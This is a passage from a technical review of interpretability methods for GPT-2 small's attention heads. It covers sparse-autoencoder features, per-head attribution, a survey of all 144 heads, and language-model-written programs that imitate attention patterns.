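Write $z_k$ for head $k$'s weighted average of values, the 64 numbers that it has before $W_O$ is applied. Kissane and colleagues laid these vectors from a layer's 12 heads end to end, which gives a single vector $z$ of 768 numbers at each token position. The SAE approximates it as

$$z = b + \sum_m a_m d_m + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_m$ is the direction that stands for feature $m$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE fails to capture. Every direction has length 1. The activation $a_m$ is how strongly the feature is present at this position, and the SAE computes it from a second learned vector $w_m$ and a constant $\beta_m$:

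$$a_m = \max(0,\; w_m \cdot z + \beta_m)$$

Training makes the error $\varepsilon$ small while penalising the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, so only a few features are active at each position. The dictionaries have 24,576 features in most layers and 49,152 in layers 5 and 7.

Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features before and after $W_O$ because it is a linear map. Before $W_O$, the first 64 numbers belong to head 0, the next 64 to head 1, and so on. $W_O$ then sums the contributions of the 12 heads into the same 768 numbers, so the output no longer shows which head supplied what. Training a separate SAE for each head would also have kept the heads apart, but it would have missed any features that several heads write together, a possibility discussed in a later section.

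The SAEs were trained on OpenWebText in sequences of 128 tokens, an eighth of GPT-2 small's context length. No head could attend further back than that in this data, so the SAEs may have no features for such behaviour.

### Dividing a feature among 12 heads

Since the SAE rebuilds $z$, each direction $d_m$ also has 768 numbers and splits into 12 slices of 64. Kissane and colleagues use the length of a slice as a rough measure of how strongly that head writes the feature. The score of head $k$ is its share of the total:

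$$S_{m,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{m,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=0}^{11} \lVert d_{m,j} \rVert}$$

The 12 heads' scores sum to 1, so a feature that lies almost entirely in one head can still have a fairly low score there. Suppose a feature has a slice of length 0.9 in L5H5. The whole direction has length 1, so the squares of the other 11 slice lengths must sum to $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$. If the remainder is spread evenly, each of those slices has length 0.131, the total is 2.35, and L5H5 scores only 0.38. If the remainder is all in one other head, that slice has length 0.436 and L5H5 scores 0.67. A score of 0.38 therefore needs comparing with 0.083, the score each head would get from an even split over all 12, and not with 1.

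Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists these shares for every feature in the set. One feature in layer 2, which a language model labelled "people's names", has shares of 0.23 for L2H2, 0.17 for L2H4, 0.16 for L2H9, 0.10 for L2H0 and 0.06 or less for each of the other heads. L2H2's share is almost three times an even split, but calling this "L2H2's feature" would be misleading, because the other heads together account for more than three quarters of the total.

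The score depends only on the SAE's weights, so one can compute it for all the features of a layer at once and sort them for each head. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how often a feature is active or how large the head's output usually is. The lengths are also measured before $W_O$ is applied, and $W_O$ may enlarge one head's output more than another's.

### Direct feature attribution

A second method measures a head's contribution on actual text. Before the cut-off at zero, the activation of a feature is a dot product, and it splits into 12 parts just as $z$ does:

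$$w_m \cdot z = w_{m,0} \cdot z_0 + w_{m,1} \cdot z_1 + \dots + w_{m,11} \cdot z_{11}$$

Each term is one head's contribution at that position. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution, after direct logit attribution. The cut-off isn't linear, but the split still holds when the feature is active because the cut-off then leaves the feature's value unchanged.

The same step works once more for the positions a head reads from. Since $z_k$ is itself a weighted sum of value vectors, the part that head $k$ contributes at position $i$ from position $j$ is its attention weight times a dot product with the value vector there:

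$$A^{(k)}_{ij}\,\bigl(w_{m,k} \cdot v^{(k)}_j\bigr)$$

Suppose L5H5 contributes 3.5 to a feature at the second B in A B C D E A B. It gives 0.8 of its attention to C, where the dot product is 4.25, and 0.2 to the first token, where it is 0.5. Then 3.4 of the 3.5 comes from C, as expected if the feature means "C is next by induction". A researcher who looks only at the texts that activate a feature would have to guess which earlier word mattered.

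To summarise a head's contribution over many texts, the group divides the sum of its squared contributions by the sum of the squared contributions of all the heads, and calls the result the fraction of variance explained. If L5H5 contributes 3.5, L5H1 contributes 0.7, and the other heads contribute nothing, L5H5's fraction is 12.25 out of 12.74, or 96%. Two heads that cancel each other both look important by this measure. Contributions of 5 and −4 give fractions of 61% and 39%, although the feature's activation rises by only 1.

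Kissane and colleagues first developed both methods on a two-layer model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (2024). One feature in that model predicts "board" when the current token has occurred before with "board" after it. L1H6, an induction head, accounts for 94% of the variance in the feature over 10 million tokens, and most of the information it moves comes from earlier occurrences of "board". Another feature is active in questions that begin with "Which", and three heads each account for more than 10% of it.

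The two methods disagreed on the "Which" feature. Direct feature attribution showed head 5 to be important, but the slice lengths did not, and the group could not explain why. The methods need not agree, because direct feature attribution uses the vectors $w_m$ and slice lengths use the directions $d_m$, which the SAE learns separately. In GPT-2 small the rankings usually agreed, but for a few heads, such as L8H5, the top features differed. The group inspected the heads by slice lengths because these take much less computation, but advised anyone repeating the work to rank features by variance explained instead.

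There is fair evidence that a high score links a feature to what the head does. In the two-layer model, 586 features scored at least 0.6 for L1H6. For each one, the group took the token whose logit the feature raises most and tested for induction by checking whether the feature was inactive before the token's first occurrence and active before later ones. Of the 586, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features with a low score for L1H6. Replacing L1H6's output with its mean turned off 443 of the 450. In GPT-2 small, 158 features in layer 6 scored at least 0.5 for L6H9, the layer's known induction head, and 117 passed the same test. Both heads already had a known role, so these results show that the score can recover a simple role, but not how well it works for a vague one.

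The split can also continue backwards through the model. If the attention patterns and layer normalisations are held fixed, a feature in one layer is a linear function of the features in earlier attention layers. Kissane and colleagues built a tool that follows these links on any prompt, but it can't follow them through the MLPs, which are not linear.

### How well the SAEs rebuild the layers

Three figures describe each SAE. The first is the average number of features active at a position. The second is the loss recovered. Let $L$ be the model's normal loss, $L_0$ its loss with the layer's attention output set to zero, and $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss when the SAE's approximation replaces that output. Then the loss recovered is

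$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}$$

If the normal loss were 3.0, and it rose to 4.0 with the layer zeroed and to 3.2 with the SAE's output substituted, the loss recovered would be 80%. The third figure is the share of features that the raters could interpret. Two of the paper's authors looked at 30 random features per layer, excluding features that almost never activate. For each feature, they read the 20 texts that activated it most and some that activated it less, then judged whether it had a clear explanation.

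| Layer | Active features | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
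| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |

(For layer 0 the paper prints a lower bound of 82.2%. This looks like a slip, since the same count, 29 of 30, gives 82.8% in layers 2 and 4.)

Over all 12 layers, the raters found 288 of 360 features interpretable, or 80%. The intervals for single layers are so wide that layer 8, at 60%, can't be reliably separated from layer 6, at 77%. But the intervals for layers 8 and 11 lie entirely below those for layers 0, 2 and 4, so features seem harder to read in at least some of the later layers. The intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the raters, who expected to have judged some features interpretable because they missed a second meaning, and some abstract features uninterpretable because they failed to see the pattern.

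Kissane and colleagues also warn that zeroing a layer may be too harsh a baseline, which would make the SAE look better than it is. They suggest recording the raw losses too, because the same percentage can correspond to a small or a large absolute loss.

The number of active features can also mislead, because a prediction may depend mostly on one of them. In *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a two-week project, an SAE trained on the key vectors of an induction head in a small two-layer model had about 90 features active at a time. On a prompt where the model should complete "Dursley", the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.88 when using the SAE's approximation of the keys. Without the strongest feature the probability was 0.008, and with only that feature it was 0.78.

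### Where the approximation fails on Mary and John

Averages over web text can hide failures on a particular task, so Kissane and colleagues also ran the model on the sentences about Mary and John with each SAE's approximation substituted in. They measured the difference between the two names' logits and how much the model's full set of predictions changed.

Using the SAE approximation in any one of layers 1 to 6 kept the gap close to normal, while using it in layer 0, 7 or 8 shrank the gap noticeably. In layers 9 to 11 the gap grew, but the model's predictions as a whole also changed a lot, so the approximation was probably breaking something. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the SAEs for these layers lack features for the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, in which case the approximation would remove those heads' suppression of "Mary".

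The result for layer 0 is the most surprising, because its SAE has the best figures in the table but still loses something required for the task. High scores on general text therefore don't guarantee that an SAE captures what a layer does in a given case.

When Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of several layers at once with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, the reconstructions were adequate for the layers containing the previous-token and induction heads, but not for those containing the duplicate-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers. This is a problem for an account of the heads, because the name movers and S-inhibition heads are among those with the strongest evidence from interventions. It also meant that the group could not trace the whole circuit through features.

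Their tentative explanation is that the middle layers use general features, such as "this token is a duplicate", while the late layers need a separate feature for each name, and each name is rare in the training text. This is plausible because most of the dictionaries have less than half as many features as the vocabulary has tokens, so they could not hold one feature per token even for a single kind of behaviour. In the two-layer model, features of the form "this token is next by induction" made up about 5% of all features in use.

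Makelov and colleagues tested how much the training text matters. They trained some SAEs on OpenWebText and others only on sentences like those about Mary and John. At each stage of the circuit, they checked whether the SAE's approximation was enough for the model to do the task, and whether the model did worse when the approximation was removed, leaving only the average and the error. The SAEs trained on the task sentences did well on both tests, and those trained on general text did badly. Makelov and colleagues think this is because the task sentences match the test much better.

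Makelov and colleagues then tried to edit the model's representation by removing one feature and adding another, for example to change which name it predicts. Standard SAEs, the kind Kissane and colleagues used, were much worse at this than vectors computed directly from the known names and positions, even when trained on the task. Two newer designs came close to those vectors. Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs split what seems to be one concept over many features and favour features with large activations. When features are used to work out what a head does, the splitting could make one role look like several, and the preference for large activations could hide a role that the head carries out with small outputs.

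### Why a head attends where it does

Direct feature attribution takes the attention pattern as given, so an SAE on the outputs can show that a feature came from an earlier "board" but not why the head attended to it. Kissane and colleagues studied why a head attends where it does only for the route from L8H6 to L9H9 in the Mary and John sentences.

*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* reports mixed results from training SAEs on the key and query vectors of L4H11, L5H1 and L9H9, rather than on attention outputs.

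- **L4H11:** the features depended on position, each spread over 10 to 20 neighbouring positions, and together they rebuilt the previous-token pattern well.
- **L5H1:** most queries had the form "I am token X" and most keys the form "I follow token X", which is the matching that induction requires. On the "Dursley" prompt, though, the rebuilt pattern gave the expected token only 0.13 of the attention, against 0.63 in the model.
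- **L9H9:** the strongest pair joined a key feature for first names with a query feature that is active after a first name has occurred. This pair was equally the strongest for "Mary" and for both occurrences of "John", so it doesn't explain why the head prefers "Mary".

The project had trouble with dead features, which never activate. Only 800 of 8,192 query features for L5H1 were in use. The project also found no clear difference between the induction heads of GPT-2 small, although SAEs on attention outputs soon suggested one.

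The "Dursley" prompt doesn't seem to fit that difference. The text first has "Mrs D", followed by "urs", and ends with "Mr D". Only "D" matches exactly, and a one-token match should be too short for L5H1, yet the head gave "urs" 0.63 of its attention. Perhaps "Mr" is close enough to "Mrs" to count towards a longer match, but one prompt isn't enough to tell.

### Whether the features belong to the model

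One criticism of SAEs in general is that the features they learn depend partly on their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in those weights. In one large case, on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They concluded that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be read as a list of what the model uses. The older SAE design, which penalizes feature activations, was more stable than a newer one that keeps a fixed number of features active. Kissane and colleagues used the older design for GPT-2 small.

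A head's top features might therefore be different after another training run. A description based on ten features of the same kind would probably still hold, since a new run should again find many of that kind, but one based on one or two odd features is more doubtful. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists two other sets of SAEs for the model's attention outputs, with 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer, that could be used to check a description.

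The second criticism is harder to answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models with random weights. An automated procedure rated these SAEs' features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Some of the structure in text evidently survives passing through a random network. The 80% in the table is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect something GPT-2 small has learned.

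Experiments on the model are better evidence than ratings. Makelov and colleagues repeated their editing test with an SAE whose directions stayed at their random starting values, and it did much worse, so training the directions adds information about the task. Deleting just three features from layer 5 lowered the model's preference for "Mary", an effect that the structure of the text alone could not produce. The features also first suggested the difference between L5H1 and L5H5, which held up in tests without any SAE. Most of the SAE-based descriptions of the other heads have not been tested this way.

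## The inspection of all 144 heads through sparse autoencoder features

In early 2024 Robert Krzyzanowski, one of the group that trained the sparse autoencoders, used them to inspect every head in GPT-2 small. He read the ten features most strongly tied to each head and wrote a short description of what they had in common. He first reported this work under the username robertzk in an interim post, *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs* (robertzk, 2024), and Kissane and colleagues included a revised version in their paper. The inspection is much broader than the studies of single tasks, but its descriptions come from reading examples.

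### How Krzyzanowski labelled a head

He used the same steps for every head:

1. Compute the head's share of each feature in its layer, using the slice lengths described in the previous section, and take the ten features with the highest share.
2. For each feature, look at the texts that activate it most and some that activate it less, the earlier tokens that contribute most to it, and the next tokens that it makes more likely.
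3. Group the ten features by concept and describe the groups.

In all ten of L8H1's features, for example, the earlier token that matters most is a preposition, such as "with" or "from", and the feature makes the same preposition more likely to come next. Krzyzanowski concluded that L8H1 may copy prepositions from earlier in the text.

He mostly did not know which heads earlier work had studied, so when one of his labels matches a known role, the match is fairly independent evidence for both.

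The inspection covered at most 1,440 of the 344,064 features in the 12 dictionaries, or about 0.4%, although some of the rest never activate. Krzyzanowski also says he spent little time on each head and looked only briefly at the example texts.

### The labels, from layer 0 to layer 11

Krzyzanowski put his terse notes on all 144 heads in a spreadsheet, and the paper has a more readable table of 43 notable heads. McCormick (2025), in *Patterns and Messages*, an independent study of what GPT-2 small's heads read and write, reports not yet being able to make sense of most of the shorthand in the spreadsheet. Some of the 43 heads have a star, which in the post means that all ten features fell into the same group. The tables below list all 43 labels, slightly reworded, and include the stars.

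| Head | Label | Starred in |
|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | six features for variants of "of" | |
| L0H5 | duplicate token (9 of 10 features) | |
| L0H9 | long-range context, such as headlines and lists | |
| L1H5 | succession or pairs | paper and post |
| L1H8 | long-range context, with very weak shares | |
| L2H0 | short phrases after words like "not", "never" and "more" | |
| L2H3 | short phrases after words like "both", "every" and "before" | post |
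| L2H5 | subjects of directions ("under") and logical relations ("both A and B") | |
| L2H7 | groups of context features | |
| L2H9 | an entity, followed by what it did | paper and post |
| L3H0 | duplicate token (8 of 10 features) | |
| L3H2 | subjects of words like "so", "of", "such" and "by" | paper and post |
| L3H6 | fragments about government bodies, phrases about extremes | |
| L3H11 | order, entirety or extremes | |

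Most features in layers 0 to 3 respond to a single word or to a pair of neighbouring words, such as "S" and whatever follows it. Some respond to topics, which in layer 0 include cars, Apple products and solar power. Six of L0H8's ten features track this kind of context.

Several labels in layers 2 and 3 describe whatever comes after a certain kind of word. L2H5, L2H9, L3H2 and L3H6 are on the 2026 list of previous-token heads by Yamagiwa and colleagues. A head that attends to the previous token could easily produce features such as "the last word was 'so'" and "the last word was 'by'", which someone reading the examples might describe in terms of grammar. So L3H2's label may be a grammatical description of this simpler behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, since these four heads give the previous token less than half of their attention on random tokens.

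| Head | Label | Starred in |
|---|---|---|
| L4H5 | typical or extreme characteristics | |
| L4H7 | weak or non-standard duplicate token | post |
| L4H11 | previous token (all ten features) | paper and post |
| L5H1 | induction on long matches | |
| L5H5 | induction | |
| L6H3 | active verbs after a comma | |
| L6H5 | short phrases about reaching agreement | |
| L6H7 | local context for certain concepts (payment, vegetation, recruiting, death) | |
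| L6H9 | induction | paper and post |
| L6H11 | endings of particular verbs and phrases | |
| L7H2 | non-standard induction | paper and post |
| L7H5 | highly polysemantic, with some groups such as family relationships | |
| L7H8 | how things are going, or a specific action taken | |
| L7H9 | reasoning and justification ("because", "for which") | |
| L7H10 | induction | paper and post |
| L8H1 | copying prepositions | paper and post |
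| L8H5 | compound phrases ("either A or B") | |
| L8H8 | comparisons of quantity or time | |
| L9H0 | specific concepts (what is happening to time, actions done to eyes) | paper and post |
| L9H2 | completing complex concepts (death, feminism, safety) | |
| L9H9 | copying, usually of names, with some induction | paper and post |
| L9H10 | words that join phrases ("from X to", "between") | |

From layer 4, the features begin to respond to more complex grammar, such as families of related verbs. In layers 7 and 8 they also respond to reasons, comparisons and relations of time and distance, and Krzyzanowski found the most abstract concepts in layer 9. Apart from the induction heads, he found layers 5 and 6 the hardest to interpret, although raters who judged random features one at a time could interpret a larger share of them in these layers than in layer 8. The difficulty may have been finding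 a theme that connected a head's ten features.

| Head | Label | Starred in |
|---|---|---|
| L10H1 | physical or spatial properties ("up", "full", "hard") | |
| L10H4 | separators in numbers (the colon in a time, the hyphen in a phone number) | |
| L10H5 | counterfactuals and tense ("if", "would", "until") | |
| L10H6 | official titles | |
| L10H10 | completing capital letters, with some context tracking | paper and post |
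| L10H11 | certain conceptual relationships | |
| L11H3 | long-range context, possibly to calibrate the model's confidence | |

Layer 10 still has some complex concepts, but layer 11, except for L11H3, mostly adjusts grammar and completes two-word phrases. McCormick used a different method, finding the vocabulary words that most resemble the vectors a head would write. On "The baseball player hit a home run", L11H3's vectors resembled baseball words at every position. This is consistent with a head that tracks the topic, but no token in the sentence attended much to those positions, and a seven-word sentence can't test for long-range context.

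Working up from layer 0, Krzyzanowski counted 39 heads (27%) with a surprising group of features that he had not seen in an earlier head. The count depends on what he found surprising and on the order of inspection, since a head is less likely to add something new after a hundred others. It is best read as a sign of variety among the model's heads.

### Agreement with heads that were already known

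The post lists nine heads whose features matched a role described in earlier work: the induction heads L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10, the previous-token head L4H11, the duplicate-token head L3H0, the copy suppressor L10H7 and the successor head L9H1.

The agreement on induction is the most convincing. These are the five heads with the highest induction scores on random tokens. The scores measure attention, while the features describe what a layer writes on web text, so the two methods are unlikely to share the same errors. (The paper also says that the features identified two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6, without naming the one it missed. This conflicts with its own table, which labels three heads in those layers as induction heads.)

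L0H5 is an even better test because Krzyzanowski labelled it a duplicate-token head two years before Yamagiwa and colleagues added it to that class. Krzyzanowski based the label on nine of the head's ten features.

The two methods agree less on L0H1 and L0H10, the other duplicate-token heads from 2022 in that layer. The table lists six features for "of" under L0H1, which would fit a head that reads mostly the current token, and omits L0H10. McCormick also examined the keys and found that, for the word "home", the vocabulary items closest to what each of L0H1, L0H5 and L0H10 looks for are mostly forms of "home". This suggests that L0H10 can match a word with itself, as a duplicate-token head should, but the evidence covers only one word.

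There is also some agreement on the heads that move letters in acronyms. Krzyzanowski found that nine of L11H4's ten features involve copying a single letter, and that L10H10 completes capital letters. For L8H11, a third letter mover, McCormick saw vectors resembling names that start with the same letter as the current word, such as "Robinson" and "Rodriguez" for "run".

The inspection mostly missed the roles that Wang and colleagues found with the sentences about Mary and John. Eleven of their 26 heads are in the paper's table, but only five have a label that fits their role in that task: L3H0, L4H11, L5H5, L6H9 and L9H9. L10H7, which the post matched to copy suppression, is a sixth. The clearest misses are the four S-inhibition heads, since the table gives L7H9 a label about reasoning and justification and omits L7H3, L8H6 and L8H10.

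These misses have two plausible explanations. Krzyzanowski suggests that the Mary and John roles are not these heads' main function, in which case the inspection is right about L7H9 and the earlier label describes something it does only occasionally. But the sparse autoencoders may also lack the necessary features. The preference for "Mary" weakens when an autoencoder's approximation replaces layer 7 or layer 8. This at least partly supports the second explanation, because an approximation that included what the S-inhibition heads write should have preserved the preference.

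An autoencoder's features may also capture a head's role on some text and miss it elsewhere. Krzyzanowski recognised copy suppression in L10H7's features, but the autoencoders probably miss the head's effect on names like "Mary".

### How many heads have one role

Krzyzanowski also judged how closely each head's ten features were related.

| The ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
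| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Clearly in two groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| None of these | 118 | 81.9% |

The paper concludes that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks, since 130 of the 144 are outside the first row. (The abstract gives the figure as "at least 90%".) The 130 include the eight heads in the second row, where only one or two features out of ten did not fit. If those features are mistakes by the autoencoder or the reader, the share falls to 85%.

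Neither published list of starred heads names all 14. The paper stars 11: L1H5, L2H9, L3H2, L4H11, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10, L8H1, L9H0, L9H9 and L10H10. The post stars these and also L2H3 and L4H7, 13 in total. L2H3 and L4H7 are less certain than the others because the paper dropped their stars without explanation, though it kept the count at 14.

Some of the best-known heads have no star. L0H5, with nine features for duplicate tokens, and L3H0, with eight, fit the description of the second row, as do L7H9, with eight features about reasoning, and L11H4, with nine about letters. L9H1 and L10H7 also have no star. Since 13 of the 14 candidates have stars, at least one of these two heads must have had some top features that did not fit its known role. This is weak evidence that L9H1 does more than succession or that L10H7 does more than copy suppression, since a single odd feature would be enough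 to exclude a head from the candidates.

### What counts as a related feature

Whether a head has one role depends on how broadly one groups its features. Each of L5H10's ten features responds to a topic and raises the probability of related words. Krzyzanowski counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but noted that one could also call it a general "context" head with a single role.

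McCormick's sentence about baseball suggests how this might work. Several of its words attended to "player" through L5H10. The key at "player" resembled words like "teammates" and "scored", and the vector that the head would write from it resembled "athlete" and "injury". If the head does the same for every topic, finding a word on that topic and writing others like it, then it has one role in the same sense as L6H9, whose ten features also predict many unrelated tokens but all do so by induction.

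The stars do not seem to follow a single standard. L9H0 has one, although its label covers what is happening to time, where focus should be and what someone does to their eyes. These look no more alike than L5H10's topics. L9H2 covers a similar mix of concepts and has no star. Some starred labels also name two things, such as "copying, usually names, with some induction" for L9H9. One person made all of these judgements, so we don't know how often a second reader would agree.

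Kissane and colleagues argue that the test is much better at ruling out a single role than at confirming one. If a head has several roles, its top ten features may all come from the most prominent one, so related features are only weak evidence that the head does nothing else. They say unrelated features falsify the claim that the head has one role. The first point seems right, but the second is too strong. They acknowledge that the inspection may have missed some single-role heads, either because ten features were too few to show the pattern or because the autoencoder had learned something misleading.

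Features that nobody can interpret also make a head look polysemantic, or at least keep it out of the first row. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every head had exactly one role, and that each of its ten features was readable with the probability found for random features in its layer, independently of the others. All ten features would then be readable for only about 34 of the 144 heads:

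$$12 \sum_{\ell=0}^{11} p_\ell^{10} \approx 34$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the share of features in layer $\ell$ that raters could interpret. In layer 8, where that share is 60%, the expected number of heads is less than 0.1. The real number would be higher, since readable features evidently cluster in some heads, such as L8H1, whose ten features were all clear. Still, many heads could fail this test even in a model with no polysemantic heads. The count of 14 is therefore weak support for any exact figure, although with 118 heads in the last row it would be surprising if most heads had only one role.

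### Features that several heads share

The ranking picks out the features that depend most on one head. This is useful for labeling that head, but it leaves out work that several heads do together. For example, Neuronpedia lists a layer 2 feature whose largest share is 0.26, from L2H2. A feature like this will appear in a head's top ten only if fewer than ten features depend more on that head. For comparison, the top feature for L7H9 has a share of 0.49.

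The same feature shows how much a label can depend on which model writes it. In explanations written for Neuronpedia, one language model described texts about technology, government orders, recipes, medical conditions, video games and films, while another described words that mark "significant or noteworthy occurrences". The feature is active on only 0.017% of tokens, or about one in 6,000. The ranking gives a rare feature the same weight as a common one with an equal share, so a head's top ten features may reveal little about what the head does most often.

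This matters most for heads with low shares across all their features. L1H8's label includes a note that its attribution is very weak, so even its top features may come mostly from other heads in layer 1, and "long-range context" could describe those heads as much as L1H8. L8H5's label is doubtful because ranking its features by variance explained picks out different ones.

The labels also leave out why a head attends where it does. L9H10's label mentions words like "between" and "from X to", but not what in the text causes the head to attend to them.

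### L10H2 copies digits and completes web addresses

Kissane and colleagues tested L10H2 without the autoencoder to check that unrelated features can reflect real differences in what a head does. The head's top features had suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text, as when "Image 2/8" leads the model to predict another 8 in "Image 5/8". They also suggested that it predicts the string of letters and digits at the end of a shortened Twitter link.

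They built a set of prompts for each behaviour. In the first set, a noun and a digit are followed by other text and then the same noun, so the model should predict the same digit. In the second, a link ends in a random code. They set the output of each layer 10 head to zero in turn and measured the average change in loss on the relevant tokens. Of the 12 heads, removing L10H2 had the largest effect on both sets.

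Copying can't easily explain both results. Repeating a digit requires information from earlier in the text, but a random code has not occurred earlier in the prompt, so a head can at most raise the probability of the kind of token that such codes contain. Repeating digits does fit with L10H2's behaviour on the Mary and John sentences, where it is one of the backup name movers and copies both names. L10H2 may therefore have one copying role that covers names and digits, and a separate role in web addresses.

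The experiment compares L10H2 only with the other heads in layer 10, so it doesn't show how important the head is to either behaviour in the model as a whole. Setting a head's output to zero also removes its average output along with anything specific to the text. Removing L10H2 could therefore do more damage than removing any other head in the layer on every kind of text, not just on these two sets of prompts. The experiment lacks a control that would test this, such as a third set of prompts on which the head's features predict no role.

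The group also tried to check other heads by searching OpenWebText for examples of the behaviour the features suggested, but the results were messier. Often the first description was too broad. For instance, a head might be involved in succession only for whole numbers, so a search for every kind of succession would return many examples on which it did nothing. The same problem probably affects many of the untested labels, since "reasoning and justification" and "certain conceptual relationships" are even broader than "succession".

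## Programs written to imitate attention patterns

Labels like "succession" or "reasoning and justification" are hard to test because it is unclear which tokens they cover. A program that takes a text and returns the attention pattern a head should have on it avoids this problem, because anyone can run it on new text and compare its output with the head's actual pattern. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write such programs for every head in GPT-2 small and three other models.

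### How a head gets its program

1. Record the head's attention patterns on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple language, and keep only the strongest 2.5% of the weights.
2. Give these weights and their tokens to a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and ask it for Python functions that produce the same pattern from the text alone. The functions can use standard tools for parsing sentences.
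3. Run the functions and rank them by Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A function that fails to run gets the worst possible score.
4. Show the second model where its best function did well and badly, and ask for one revision.
5. Keep whichever version does better on stories that the earlier steps did not use.

*ViewLLM*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, has short examples of such functions. One parses the sentence, puts weight between each word and the words that depend on it grammatically, and rescales each row of the grid so that it sums to one.

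The 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, cost about $150 in total, or nine cents a head. By comparison, three researchers spent much of a mentoring programme studying L10H7.

The first step may hide a head's rare behaviour. The pattern for a 40-token text is a grid of 1,600 cells, so 2.5% is 40 cells, an average of one per reading position. If a head attends mainly to the first token from most positions, nearly all of those 40 cells will be first-token weights. The input to the model that writes the program may then omit the few places where the head does something else.

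### The match on GPT-2 small

To report how well a program fits, Hayes and colleagues used a second measure. Let $A_{ij}$ be the head's real attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $\hat{A}_{ij}$ the program's prediction. The match is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

The match between a head's attention pattern and a program's is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they never put weight in the same place. It is calculated by taking the smaller and the larger of the two weights at each position, then dividing the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to another, while the program gives everything to the first token, the smaller weights sum to 0.9 and the larger ones to 1.1, so the match is about 0.82.

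If each row of both patterns sums to one and the patterns overlap on a share $o$ of their attention weight, the match is $o/(2-o)$. A match of 0.5 therefore means that they overlap on two thirds of the weight.

Hayes and colleagues scored each head against the program written for it and against the programs written for the model's other heads. In many cases, another head's program matched better. This is partly because there are many other programs, and only one has to do slightly better. But a program written from a head's own patterns should have an advantage on that head. When another program matches better anyway, it probably describes a tendency that several heads share, and it is poor evidence of what distinguishes one head from another.

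The best programs for GPT-2 small have an average match of 69%, which corresponds to putting about 82% of the attention weight in the right place. The comparison with larger models is less clear, because the paper's main text gives Llama-3B an average of 79%, but the appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as moderate compared with the high matches in GPT-2.

The best programs did much better than three baselines: attending to a random token from each position, attending to the same random token from every position, and spreading attention evenly. A harder baseline for GPT-2 small is a program that always attends to the first token. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of all attention goes to that token, so this program would have an average match of at least 0.4 on their sentences without using any information about the words. A match of 0.69 is useful only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

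### Heads best matched by first-token programs

To see what kinds of program fit which layers, Hayes and colleagues had the model that wrote the programs sort them into six categories, using the short description at the top of each program. They then gave each head the category of its best program. A substantial fraction of GPT-2 small's heads fell into the first-token category. First-token programs dominate the early layers, and syntax-based programs make up a larger share in the middle layers.

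The map sorts each row by type, so it shows how many heads of each type a layer has but not which heads they are. The categories are also coarse. Hayes and colleagues warn that two programs in the first-token category can behave differently on other tokens.

A first-token program is the best match for some heads in the early layers, which is puzzling because Vig and Belinkov found that heads there pay little attention to the first token. Ran-Milo and colleagues left the first three layers out of their averages because attention to the first token is known to be weaker there. One possible explanation is that the programs fit worst in the early layers, so a first-token program may be the best match only because the rest of the library fits even worse. Vig and Belinkov also used different texts, sentences from Wikipedia.

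The cause of the heavy attention to the first token in later layers is better understood. It comes from the heads' query biases, which line up with three extremely large coordinates of the first position's processed embedding. When Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the three matching columns of the key matrices, the average weight on the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.367, while zeroing three random columns left it unchanged. Swapping the processed signals of the first two positions cut the average weight to 0.035. This boost is the same for every reading position and hardly depends on which word comes first, so a program can imitate it without using the words.

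A good match is weak evidence about the role of a head that attends mostly to the first token. If an induction head attends to the first token at 95% of positions and copies at the other 5%, a program that always attends to the first token would match it at about 0.90 but miss the copying that makes the head useful. The more a head attends to the first token, the less of its attention is left to carry information, and the match does not measure what that remaining attention does.

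Testing on simple stories makes the problem worse. L10H2 helps predict the codes at the end of shortened web links, which are unlikely to occur in TinyStories, so a program could match L10H2 perfectly on every story and still be wrong about web text. First-token attention is best recorded as a category separate from the roles, because it describes where a head attends. A head in that category may have any role or none.

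### Replacing heads with their programs

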